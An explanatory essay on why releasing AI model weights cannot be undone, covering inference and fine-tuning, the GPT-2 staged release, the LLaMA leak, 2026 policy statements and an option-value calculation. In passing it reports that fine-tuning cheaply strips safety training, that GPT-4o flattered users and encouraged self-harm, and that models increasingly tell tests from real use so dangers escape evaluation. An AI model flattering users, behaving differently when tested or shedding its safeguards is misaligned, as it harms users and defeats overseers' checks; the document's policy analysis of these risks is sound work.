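# The irreversibility of releasing AI model weights as an argument in open-weights policy

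## What releasing model weights means and which controls it ends

Model weights are the learned numbers that determine how an AI model responds to an input. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and give users access over the internet. Others publish them, so that anyone with enough computing power can run, study and change the model. A developer that has published weights cannot retrieve the copies. Since 2019, researchers, companies and governments have argued about how much this irreversibility should count in decisions about whether to publish.

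Few participants in the open-weights debate dispute that releasing weights is irreversible. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open weights, concedes that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Anthropic, which hosts its models and keeps their weights private, made much the same point that month. The two sides disagree about what follows from this, which depends largely on how models run and who can interfere.

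### From a file of numbers to a running model

OpenAI published the weights of its model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. The model has about 117 billion weights, which fit in a file of 60.8 GiB, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). During training, a program shows the model vast amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. Producing the file took 2.1 million hours of work by H100s, a type of data-centre chip, or about 240 years on a single chip, but copying it costs almost nothing.

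To run the model, a computer loads the weights into memory. A program splits the user's text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these numbers through the model's layers, combining them with the weights, to compute a score for each of the roughly 201,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. The program uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Engineers call this inference. OpenAI has no part in it, and the computer can do it offline.

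Fine-tuning continues a model's training from where the developer stopped. Someone collects examples of the behaviour they want and adjusts the weights until the model's answers resemble them. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) gives the example of adding text in a language that the original training data lacked. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than training a new model.

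The same procedure can remove safeguards, because a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also encoded in its weights. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment by Lermen and colleagues, who undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Yang and colleagues needed only about a hundred examples for a similar result. Safeguards can also be weakened by accident, as Qi and colleagues found when they fine-tuned a model on harmless data.

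An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, most developers of these models withhold the training code and data, and some attach restrictive licences. The missing pieces hardly matter for irreversibility, because the weights are enough to run and alter the model. A hosted model is one that users can reach only through its provider's servers. Some providers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, but the altered weights stay with the provider.

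### One fraud on two kinds of model

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes the case of a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. The company's investigators disrupted the operations they found, used what they learned to strengthen safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with authorities and other firms. A fraud like this could use either an open-weights or a closed model, so it is useful for comparing the two.

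Fraudsters who use a hosted model need an account. If they want thousands of affectionate messages to send to victims, each message starts as a request to the provider's servers, where filters can scan both the request and the reply. Heavy traffic from one account may hit a rate limit. If an analyst spots the pattern, the provider can close the account and adjust its filters to catch the next group that tries the same method.

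None of these controls is foolproof. Fraudsters open new accounts or find wording that gets past the filters. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese open-weight developer Z.AI, adds that customers can override a hosted model's safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some hosts sell. Still, every new attempt passes through the provider's servers, so the provider has another chance to notice it.

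If the same group instead downloads gpt-oss-120b, it can run the model on a rented machine with a single 80 GB graphics chip. It can leave off any filters OpenAI supplied with the model. If the model refuses to write the messages, the group can fine-tune it or look for a copy that somebody else has already altered. OpenAI receives no signal that any of this is happening. If the police told OpenAI about the fraud a year later, the company could publish a more cautious version, but the group could ignore it. Banks, app stores and the police can still act against the fraud, but OpenAI can no longer do so through the model.

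Toh and Jain list what a host can do and a releaser cannot. Applied to the fraud, the main controls compare like this:

| Control | Hosted model | After the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The provider can scan requests and link them to an account | The developer sees nothing by default |
| Rate limits | The provider caps how much one account can generate | Only the user's own hardware sets a cap |
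| Patching | The provider changes the model or its filters once, for everybody | The developer can offer a fix, and each user decides whether to install it |
| Revocation for one user | The provider closes the account | A licence may forbid the use, but the copy still works |
| Retirement, or revocation for all | The provider switches the model off | The developer can take down its own download page, but existing copies still work |

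Providers do use the controls in the bottom rows of the table. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that users were downloading more than three million times a month. If evaluators had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could not have undone the release.

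A developer can also restore a model it has retired. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that Anthropic cut off all access to its two newest models in June 2026, after the US Commerce Department barred it from giving foreigners access. The company restored them on July 1, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. A customer who had built a product on those models might instead conclude that it is risky to depend on a model the provider can withdraw. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, describes the loss of these controls as permanent and a source of lasting misuse risk, but it also lists a benefit of open weights, which is that no provider can change or withdraw a model its users rely on.

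### Four claims inside "irreversible"

People who call a release irreversible usually mean several things at once. They are separate claims, and the evidence for them differs in strength.

Releasing a model's weights most obviously ends anyone's ability to recall the copies. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) explains that a developer can work with the sites that distribute a model to stop further downloads, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on directly. Mistral AI, a French developer, published its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central point that anyone could shut down. Even so, Bengio and colleagues regard deletion from the big hosting sites as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones.

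A developer also cannot force anyone to install updated safeguards, even if it knows where every copy of the model is. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, observe that the users a patch is meant to stop have the best reason not to install it. Well-meaning users may well install it, so patches can reduce accidents but do little about deliberate misuse.

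Releasing a model's weights reduces the developer's ability to see how the model is used, though less completely than is usually claimed. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where an open-weight model can run: on the user's own machines, on a general cloud service, or on a platform that specialises in serving models to customers. The developer can't see use in any of these places by default. But a specialised platform knows which models its customers are using, and the developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with it. Use on private hardware is the hardest to observe.

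Finally, modified versions spread without the developer's help. Tse and colleagues explain that ordinary users don't need the skill to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can strip them and publish the result for others to download and run as it is. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Developers run their safety tests on the original model, so they learn little from them about the modified versions.

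Considering the loss of each control separately makes it easier to judge what a given remedy could achieve. A safeguard that survived fine-tuning would make dangerous modified versions rarer, but it would not allow anyone to recall copies already released. An agreement with hosting platforms would restore some monitoring of how people use a model, but it would not cover private use.

### Computing power as a remaining point of control

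Running model weights requires hardware, which is expensive for the largest models. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Beyond Release* that running even a compressed form of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B locally took at least eight H100 chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more, excluding servers. For DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, the chips cost about $256,000. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors.

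Most people would rent computing hardware instead of buying it, and the company renting it out can refuse a customer or comply with a court order. Similarly, NTIA notes that takedown requests have more force against large or heavily used models because these are more likely to depend on commercial data centres.

How much control over access to computing hardware helps depends on the model. The smaller of OpenAI's two open-weight models, gpt-oss-20b, runs on a system with 16 GB of memory, which many home computers have. Users can also shrink large models by storing each weight less precisely, and developers can train small models to imitate large ones. Solaiman and colleagues mention an imitation of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 that fits on a personal computer. These versions usually perform somewhat worse, so the control is strongest over the largest models at full size. Cloud companies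 and governments hold this control, and the developer can only ask them to use it.

### The argument in premises

Seger and colleagues gave the argument for caution its classic form in 2023: release has no "undo" function if serious harms appear, so developers should deliberate carefully before they release a highly capable model. Spelled out, with the step that usually goes unstated, it runs:

1. A developer that has released a model's weights cannot undo the release.
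2. Some of the serious harms a release makes possible may come to light only afterwards.
3. Where harms may come to light late, a step that nobody can undo calls for stronger evidence of safety than a step that somebody can reverse.
4. So releasing a model's weights calls for stronger evidence of safety than hosting the same model.

The GPT-4o episode is a small example of the second premise, since the fault was discovered after the update went live. Bengio and colleagues give a more general reason to accept that premise. Models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability can go undetected before deployment.

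The conclusion is a comparison. It does not set a particular standard of evidence or require that any given model stay closed, so people who favor quite different policies can accept it. Seger and colleagues expected that developers should not open-source some future models, at least at first. Anthropic cites the impossibility of withdrawing weights, but it opposes a ban on open-weight models and wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) contains the mildest version of the argument, that irreversibility makes every action before release more important.

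The argument from irreversibility often appears alongside a different one about missing safeguards. Tse and colleagues want developers of open-weight models to trigger safety evaluations at lower levels of capability, partly because a host's safeguards and access limits reduce the risk, and a developer who releases the weights has no such protections. That reason would apply even if the developer could recall every copy, since it concerns how dangerous the model is at release. Irreversibility matters when someone discovers a danger later and needs to act on it.

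Critics dispute different premises of the argument. Those who think that takedowns, or safeguards built to survive fine-tuning, can withdraw or repair a release in practice reject the first premise. Others dispute the second because they would count only marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what closed models, already released models and other technology make possible. On their view, a harm that surfaces later counts against the release only if the release made a difference to it. Forecasts that other developers will soon publish equivalent models also count against the second premise, because a permanent release may then add risk for only a few months.

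Two more objections dispute the third premise rather than the facts. The first is that scientists also publish findings that people can't be made to forget, and most fields require no special proof of safety beforehand, so one may ask why weights should be treated differently. The second is that permanent access is valuable to the people who depend on it, and requiring more evidence before release makes them wait longer for it.

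The first premise matters more for persistent autonomous agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue goals over long periods without a person directing each step. Toh and Jain's five-level scale of autonomy starts at 0, for systems that only answer prompts. Persistent agents belong at level 3, for systems that act for extended periods with delegated authority, or level 4, for those that can also acquire resources, start further agents or change their own deployment. A provider can stop an agent that depends on a hosted model by cutting off access, but if the agent runs on downloaded weights, stopping it is up to whoever controls the machine.

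## How the argument arose between 2019 and 2023

On February 14, 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could continue a short prompt with a page of fairly coherent text. Machine-learning researchers at the time usually published their trained models. OpenAI published a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data.

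In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the misuses of its model that it feared, including misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive posts, spam and phishing. It knew that other groups could reproduce the model and publish it themselves, but argued that withholding it would keep the number of such groups small at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. It called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be the wrong one. OpenAI did not argue in the announcement that a release cannot be undone. Other people made that argument over the following months.

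### GPT-2 in four steps

In February OpenAI had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing a family of models gradually, smallest first, so that people could study the effects of each before the next came out. Meanwhile it shared the larger versions privately with research partners. MIT Technology Review described staged release as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance.

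| Step in 2019 | Weights in the published model | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million (first given as 117 million) | Worries about fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing |
| May | 355 million (first given as 345 million) | More risk than the smallest model, but many groups could already train something similar |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
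| November | 1.5 billion | No strong evidence of misuse so far |

Each of these releases was permanent, so OpenAI could respond to misuse only by postponing or changing later ones. In its August update, it said that malicious use of the 774-million-weight model might change its plans for the largest one.

OpenAI released the final, full version of GPT-2 on November 5 (Synced, 2019). By then, its partners at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text on a ten-point scale. The full model scored 6.91, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. OpenAI took the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release. But its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, a rate the company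 considered too low for the detector to be used alone.

OpenAI had seen people discuss GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but it had found no working code or instructions for such misuse and no cases of it. It conceded that it could not know about every threat. Its nine months of observation were also limited evidence, because the public had only had the smaller models and OpenAI could not monitor private use of them. Still, OpenAI (2024) later told the US government that the lack of significant misuse had given it the confidence to publish the full weights.

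### The replications

Many researchers had thought from the start that the caution was misplaced. The day after the announcement, Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction among academic language researchers as largely negative and said some had accused OpenAI of seeking media attention. The digital-rights group EFF published an objection that a respected laboratory endangered the field's norms of open publication by withholding a model on its own initiative.

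OpenAI also had defenders, including Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student who wrote *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* for The Gradient in reply to a call to publish the model. Zelikman expected somebody to put an equivalent model online within months, and noted that the governments and large companies with most to gain from misusing it could build their own. Even so, Zelikman thought the delay was worthwhile because it gave lawmakers a chance to respond.

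Replications of GPT-2 soon followed. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, trained a model of GPT-2's full size and initially planned to publish it. In an *Addendum* on the model's quality, Leahy reported that it was much worse than OpenAI's. It scored 109.47 on a test of predicting words in long passages, where lower scores are better, while the original scored 8.63. Leahy still withheld the model, partly because someone might use it as a shortcut to a stronger one.

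A group at Brown University made the opposite choice and published its model's weights after OpenAI's August release. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues reported that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had replicated many of the original results, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that OpenAI's strategy of delay could not work as intended because plenty of others could also replicate the results. They also thought that publishing a large language model would help defenders, because such models were the best available tools for detecting machine-written text.

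When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November, it acknowledged that larger models had come out since August. It went ahead partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release. The replications had made this final step less consequential and weakened the case for withholding GPT-2. They also showed that withholding a model works only until another capable group publishes a similar one. Releases remained just as hard to reverse, since nobody could recall the Brown students' weights either.

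### Who first said it could not be undone

The earliest clear statement of the irreversibility argument in the open-weights debate seems to be from July 2019, midway through the GPT-2 release. In *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019) described an "access ratchet", in which increased access to technology "cannot generally be undone." The paper covered synthetic media in general, including fake video and cloned voices.

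Their ratchet covers the steps by which a technique becomes a sustained harm, as well as the publication of a file. Malicious people first have to learn that the technique exists, then turn it into something usable, and then find it worthwhile enough to keep using. A technology becomes harder to deal with as it moves along this path. Face2Face, a method for changing a person's expressions on video, had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product, and its inventors had withheld their code. Photorealistic synthetic faces had moved further along. Researchers had been able to generate them for over a year, and new websites let people with no technical skill do so too.

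Ovadya and Whittlestone set out options for what to release, when, and to whom, and did not conclude that researchers should keep such work secret. A laboratory could set a fixed delay, reassess the risk every two months, or wait until somebody else had published the same technique. Slower access might give society time to build defences. They treated the irreversibility of release as a reason to think about timing, but left open how long any particular delay should be.

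Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, made the argument more general that October in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (2019). She calls the problem Pandora's box. A researcher who waits can still publish later, but once research is released, "it cannot be reined in." Since nobody can predict how people will misuse AI, both facts favour holding back. This is an early form of the argument from option value, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

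Crootof immediately warned that a strong version of that principle would stop people from publishing useful work, since almost any research might have unknown harmful uses, and that a company could exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that served its own interests. Crootof proposed that the field agree in advance on what to weigh, including how likely a harm is, how long it would last and whether anyone could correct it. The last two factors concern whether the harm is lasting, which is separate from whether the release is. A permanent release may cause only temporary harm, and a hosted model may do damage that nobody can repair even though its provider can switch it off.

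OpenAI itself made the argument in 2020, when it launched GPT-3. This time it hosted the model and sold access through an API, an interface for customers' programs. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would fund its research, most organisations could not afford to run such large models, and the company could respond to misuse more easily. Because it was hard to predict what people would do with the models, OpenAI felt an API was safer than an open-source release "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications."

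The safety reason came last of the three, after the financial one. This is the kind of case Crootof had in mind, though the order doesn't make the safety reason false. From then on, developers who cited irreversibility often had a commercial interest in the same conclusion.

### Access without the file

With GPT-2, OpenAI had treated release as a question of how much to publish and when. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that developers should instead seek control over how people use a model. A weights file is information that people can copy, but it is also a tool that can be run on a suitable computer. A developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane called this structured access, and GPT-3's API was an early example.

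Shevlane's main objection to publishing selectively was that no amount of information enables only the good uses. Microsoft researchers had tried a form of this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive, by publishing the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users who found substitute code online could use the full model, and the rest couldn't run it at all. GPT-2's smaller versions had the same weakness, since they were worse at harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

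Another difficulty is permanence, because people cannot later "revoke the information that they chose to share," as Shevlane put it. This matters because a technology's effects are hard to forecast and can change as other tools appear. Information also spreads beyond the people who first receive it. Hosting the model avoids both problems.

Shevlane proposed structured access, in which outside researchers could study or fine-tune a model through a controlled interface. Unlike a waiting period, this arrangement could continue indefinitely. Shevlane accepted the concern that it would give developers a great deal of power over everyone else, and suggested that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access. Shevlane added that open release gives each user the freedom to use a model but gives the public no say over how others use it. That distinction is fair, but in 2022 outside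 oversight was still only a proposal, while companies already controlled access to their models.

### EleutherAI's reasons for publishing

Leahy had withheld a GPT-2 replica in 2019, but in July 2020 he, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI, a volunteer group that set out to build an open replica of GPT-3. It published GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022.

EleutherAI's members believed they could not prevent these models from spreading. Leahy told VentureBeat that falling costs would make such models common "whether we release a model or not." The group thought the most useful thing it could do was give academics and others with little money a model to study. EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* listed well-funded organisations that had already built comparable systems, including several in China. The group expected the most dangerous 1% of actors to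 cause more than 99% of the damage, and thought those actors would get the technology anyway. It considered keeping the technology from them "futile" and thought delay would not solve the problem either.

Stella Biderman of EleutherAI later told US senators that the decision not to release models like GPT-3 had held back research on their capabilities, limitations and biases.

EleutherAI argued that withholding a model has drawbacks now and prevents little harm later, which is consistent with release being permanent. The group had experienced the drawbacks directly, but in 2022 it had weaker support for the claim that withholding prevents little. GPT-NeoX-20B appeared well over a year after GPT-3 and had 20 billion weights to GPT-3's 175 billion, so the public was still some way behind. A capable state might have caught up sooner, but an ordinary fraudster probably had to wait.

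### The LLaMA leak

Giving the weights to selected people was a compromise between offering an API and publishing them in full, but it depended on every recipient keeping them private. In 2022, the British company Stability AI released a hosted version of its image generator Stable Diffusion, planning to publish the weights afterwards. Somebody leaked them 12 days later, as Irene Solaiman recounts in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

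On February 24, 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights. It published a paper and some code, but researchers had to apply for the weights, and the licence allowed only non-commercial use. Meta considered applications from universities, public bodies, civil society and industrial laboratories case by case.

About a week later, someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Another person submitted the link to Meta's code repository, suggesting it would save the company bandwidth. Meta kept giving approved researchers access and defended its approach as balancing openness and responsibility.

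The company also sent takedown notices under US copyright law. GitHub, a site where programmers share code, removed a project containing a script that downloaded the leaked weights. The company also targeted copies on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The notices made LLaMA harder to find, but they did not remove the torrent or the copies people had already downloaded.

Within weeks, programmers were running the smaller models on laptops. Researchers at Stanford, who had obtained LLaMA through Meta's application process, spent less than $600 fine-tuning the smallest one to follow instructions and called the result Alpaca. They soon closed their public demonstration, citing its cost and the model's tendency to produce false or harmful text. The training data and code stayed online, so anyone with the leaked weights could make something similar.

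Meta shared LLaMA widely enough that one recipient could publish it, even though Meta had not decided to do so itself. Shevlane had identified this problem with passing information to a select group. The relevant moment for judging irreversibility may therefore be when the weights first leave the developer's control, before the official release.

On June 6, 2023, after LLaMA's weights had leaked, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They argued that Meta should have expected LLaMA to spread and had done little to prevent abuse. As an example, they said that LLaMA had complied with a request to write a letter in which the writer pretends to be somebody's son and asks for money, while ChatGPT had refused. They asked how Meta had assessed the risks before release and what it had done since the leak. Meta could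 have added the safeguard missing in the senators' example before release, but after the leak it could no longer add it to every copy. Six weeks after the letter, Meta deliberately published the weights of Llama 2.

### From a delay to a threshold

Three works from 2023 show how the argument changed, although the first still belongs largely to the earlier debate. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* was written by Solaiman, who had led OpenAI's 2019 report on GPT-2 and was now at Hugging Face. It arranges release options on a scale from fully closed models, through staged, hosted and API access, to downloadable and fully open ones. The more open the release, the less control developers have over risk and the more thoroughly outsiders can examine the system. Solaiman treats irreversibility as part of that loss of control, not as a separate argument for keeping a model closed.

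Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* treats the time between steps of a staged release as an opportunity to monitor misuse and study possible harms. It gives no standard interval but says that substantial research generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. For leaks like Stable Diffusion's, it recommends better protection during those stages.

In July 2023 Markus Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which dealt with models that might be capable of causing severe harm to the public. They argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to make a deployed model reliably safe, and that models can spread quickly because running one costs far less than training it. Irreversibility is mainly part of the third problem, but it worsens the other two because a developer cannot fix every copy of a model when a danger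 is discovered late.

Anderljung and colleagues proposed regulation as the remedy. They wanted developers to assess risks before deployment, submit to outside scrutiny and keep monitoring their models afterwards. They suggested governments might enforce these standards through a supervisory authority or a licensing system. They also thought it prudent not to open-source frontier models with potentially dangerous capabilities until someone could show that doing so was safe.

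Seger and colleagues made irreversibility more prominent that September by pointing out that releasing a model has no "undo" function. They recommended, among other things, rigorous risk assessments before any decision to open-source a model and shared standards for which parts of it to release. They also suggested that developers could pursue some of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as by giving researchers privileged access, and said that governments should enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough.

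Some of the same people were involved throughout. Whittlestone and Miles Brundage, who had worked on OpenAI's staged release, were among Anderljung's co-authors, and Ovadya was among Seger's. But in 2019 OpenAI planned to publish the largest GPT-2 in a few months unless it found a reason not to, while the 2023 proposals would require the developer of a sufficiently dangerous model to show that release was safe enough, however long that took.

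Part of the reason was that people had different harms in mind. Society could observe fake news and spam and adjust to them, and the GPT-2 experiment was designed to allow this. The 2023 authors were concerned with future models that might help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack. Waiting to see what happened after each release would be a poor way to learn about those risks.

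The two approaches still overlap. Seger and colleagues expected some models to become safe to publish as defences improved, so their threshold could also produce a delay. Unlike a delay under the other approach, it would end when the evidence was good enough. None of the three works specified a precise level of risk at which a developer should stop.

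## The case for demanding more evidence before an irreversible release

Anderljung, Seger and their colleagues wanted developers to show that a highly capable model was safe enough before publishing it, but they mostly did not explain why a permanent step should need more evidence than a temporary one. Economists studying when to cut down a forest had worked out an answer in 1974. Their reasoning supports the cautious position that scientists and one leading AI company set out in 2026, but it also shows where that position fails.

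### The cautious position in 2026

Bengio and colleagues wrote for governments facing what they call an evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio and colleagues avoid recommending specific policies, but they say developers of open-weight models should evaluate the risks before releasing them, to avoid catastrophic harm. They want these models to get the same tests as closed models, plus tests that cover what people could do with a fine-tuned version.

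Forecasting a model's harm before release is difficult because capabilities can develop unpredictably and the developer has the least experience of the model at that point. In 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They released the models with extra safeguards. A company that publishes the weights cannot adjust such safeguards later, so it has to resolve the doubt before release or accept the risk.

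Bengio and colleagues also point out that a series of releases may add a lot of risk even if each one adds an acceptable amount. If all the models were hosted, providers could withdraw a few once the total risk looked too high. When the weights are public, the total falls only if society's defences improve or people lose interest in the older models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a statement on July 27, 2026, just after Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, reported that the Trump administration was considering action against open models. It also reported that Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign a letter, backed by Microsoft and others, that defended them.

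Amodei worries that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways their developers did not intend. He thinks open-weight models may carry more of this risk, partly because "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn." This concern is secondary to his main fear, which is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military superiority or repression. That fear does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights.

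Despite this belief, Amodei opposes the ban under discussion, which would have stopped US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He doubts that the people planning an attack are legitimate US companies. The ban would shield American AI firms from competition and do nothing about the dangerous copies. He also calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good."

Amodei instead wants mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. He welcomes industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He says that whether open models are riskier, and whether developers can reduce the risk, "should emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance." He thinks the tests would have to be global to be effective, and that China might agree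 to some cooperation because it also has an interest in preventing biological attacks.

His strongest example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even if everything went well. If a developer discovered such a capability after publishing the weights, it could not hold attackers back while defenders caught up.

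Amodei asks for the same tests for open and closed models but does not say whether open-weight models should have to meet a higher standard on them. If irreversibility matters, they should, and the economics of irreversible decisions gives a way to work out how much higher that standard should be.

### Why waiting has a value

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers how to decide on development that would permanently alter the environment. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) retells its example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either preserve for recreation or open to loggers. If they preserve the forest, they can still open it to loggers next year, but once it is cleared, it is effectively gone for good.

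Suppose the authorities don't yet know how valuable the forest is but expect to know more in a year. An ordinary cost-benefit analyst would approve logging if its expected benefits exceeded its expected costs. Arrow and Fisher showed that this comparison leaves out the value of being able to act on what the authorities learn, which is lost if they log now. The expected net benefit of logging now therefore has to exceed that of waiting, which is a stricter test than exceeding zero.

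Claude Henry, a French economist, published a similar result the same year. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) states that a rational person who expects more information before making later choices will take a less irreversible position today. The subjects' choices in their experiment strongly supported this.

Economists call the missing cost option value, or quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the calculation for a choice between developing land and preserving it, where the truth about future benefits comes out at the start of a second period. Someone who has waited can then choose whichever option has turned out better. Someone who expects to learn nothing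 has to choose whichever looks better on average. Option value is the difference between the two:

option value = E[max(develop, preserve)] − max(E[develop], E[preserve])

Here E means the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The difference can't be negative, because a person who learns the truth can always ignore it. It is zero if nothing they might learn would change their choice. The result doesn't depend on any dislike of risk.

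### A two-period example

The same calculation works for model weights. Suppose a model would bring society benefits worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10% chance that it also has a dangerous capability, which would cause harm of 150 in the second period if people could still use the model then. At the start of the second period, everyone learns whether the model has the capability. The numbers are illustrative, and benefits in the two periods count equally.

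| Choice | Period one | Period two if safe (90%) | Period two if harmful (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release the weights now | 10 | 10 | 10 − 150 = −140 | 5 |
| Wait, learn, and release only if safe | 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Host now and revoke if harmful | 10 | 10 | 0 | 19 |

Releasing the weights now brings benefits of 20 and an expected harm of 15, for a net value of 5, so it would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. But waiting and then releasing only if the model is safe is worth 9. Waiting gives up the entire first period's benefit but is still better because it avoids the harm.

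In Fisher's terms, the option value is 9, because a developer that waited and learned the truth would get 9, while one that waited and learned nothing would do best never to release the model, which is worth 0. Immediate release is worth 5. Subtracting the option value from that gives −4, so the developer should wait.

Hosting the model is better still, at 19, because the provider collects the first period's benefit and switches the model off if it turns out to be harmful. Irreversibility accounts for the difference of 14 between hosting and releasing in this example.

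That figure overstates the value of hosting, because it assumes that a hosted model is as useful as an open-weight one. Many people want open weights because they can change the model and keep it. If hosting brought benefits of only 4 per period, hosting throughout would be worth 7.6, which is less than waiting. The developer could instead use a simple staged release, hosting the model in the first period and publishing the weights in the second if it proved safe, which would be worth 13.

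The example also shows how much stronger the evidence of safety has to be. If the chance of harm is *p*, releasing now has an expected value of 20 − 150*p*, while waiting has an expected value of 10 − 10*p*. Releasing now has a positive expected value when *p* is below about 13.3%, but it beats waiting only when *p* is below about 7.1%. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 10% should wait, even though releasing now has a positive expected value. The thresholds depend on the invented numbers, but the standard is stricter because the developer can learn more before taking an irreversible step.

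### When waiting is not worth it

Now suppose that waiting teaches the developer nothing. Releasing now is worth 5, releasing in the second period is worth 10 − 15 = −5, and never releasing is worth 0, so releasing now is the best choice. As Fisher explains, the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime.

Real tests provide some information about whether a model is dangerous, but not all of it. Suppose the developer spends the first period on tests that never flag a safe model but catch only half of dangerous ones. Waiting is then worth 2, which is less than immediate release is worth. Waiting would be the better choice only if the tests caught more than about 71% of dangerous models.

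One of the best arguments for caution is that models are getting better at telling tests from real use, which is a good reason to distrust a reassuring test result. But if the tests are bad enough, running them for another six months won't help much. A developer in that position would gain more from better tests, or from watching how people use a hosted version, than from simply delaying the release.

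Sometimes people can learn what they need only by taking the irreversible step. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, shows that in this case the reason for holding back can disappear, and gives the release of genetically modified organisms as an example. Releasing model weights is partly like this, since nobody can fully predict what thousands of strangers will do with a model until they have it. But developers can learn a good deal beforehand by giving auditors full access, or by fine-tuning the model for harmful purposes themselves, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. What they learn only after release can improve their next model, but it comes too late for the one already released.

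Rivals can also make waiting pointless. Suppose another developer will publish an equivalent model in the second period whatever the first developer does. If the first developer waits, society gets nothing in the first period, then a benefit of 10 and an expected harm of 15 from the rival's model. Waiting is again worth −5, while releasing now is still worth 5. Hosting the model in the first period is also worth 5, so the power to revoke access adds no value, because the provider can switch off its own model but not the rival's.

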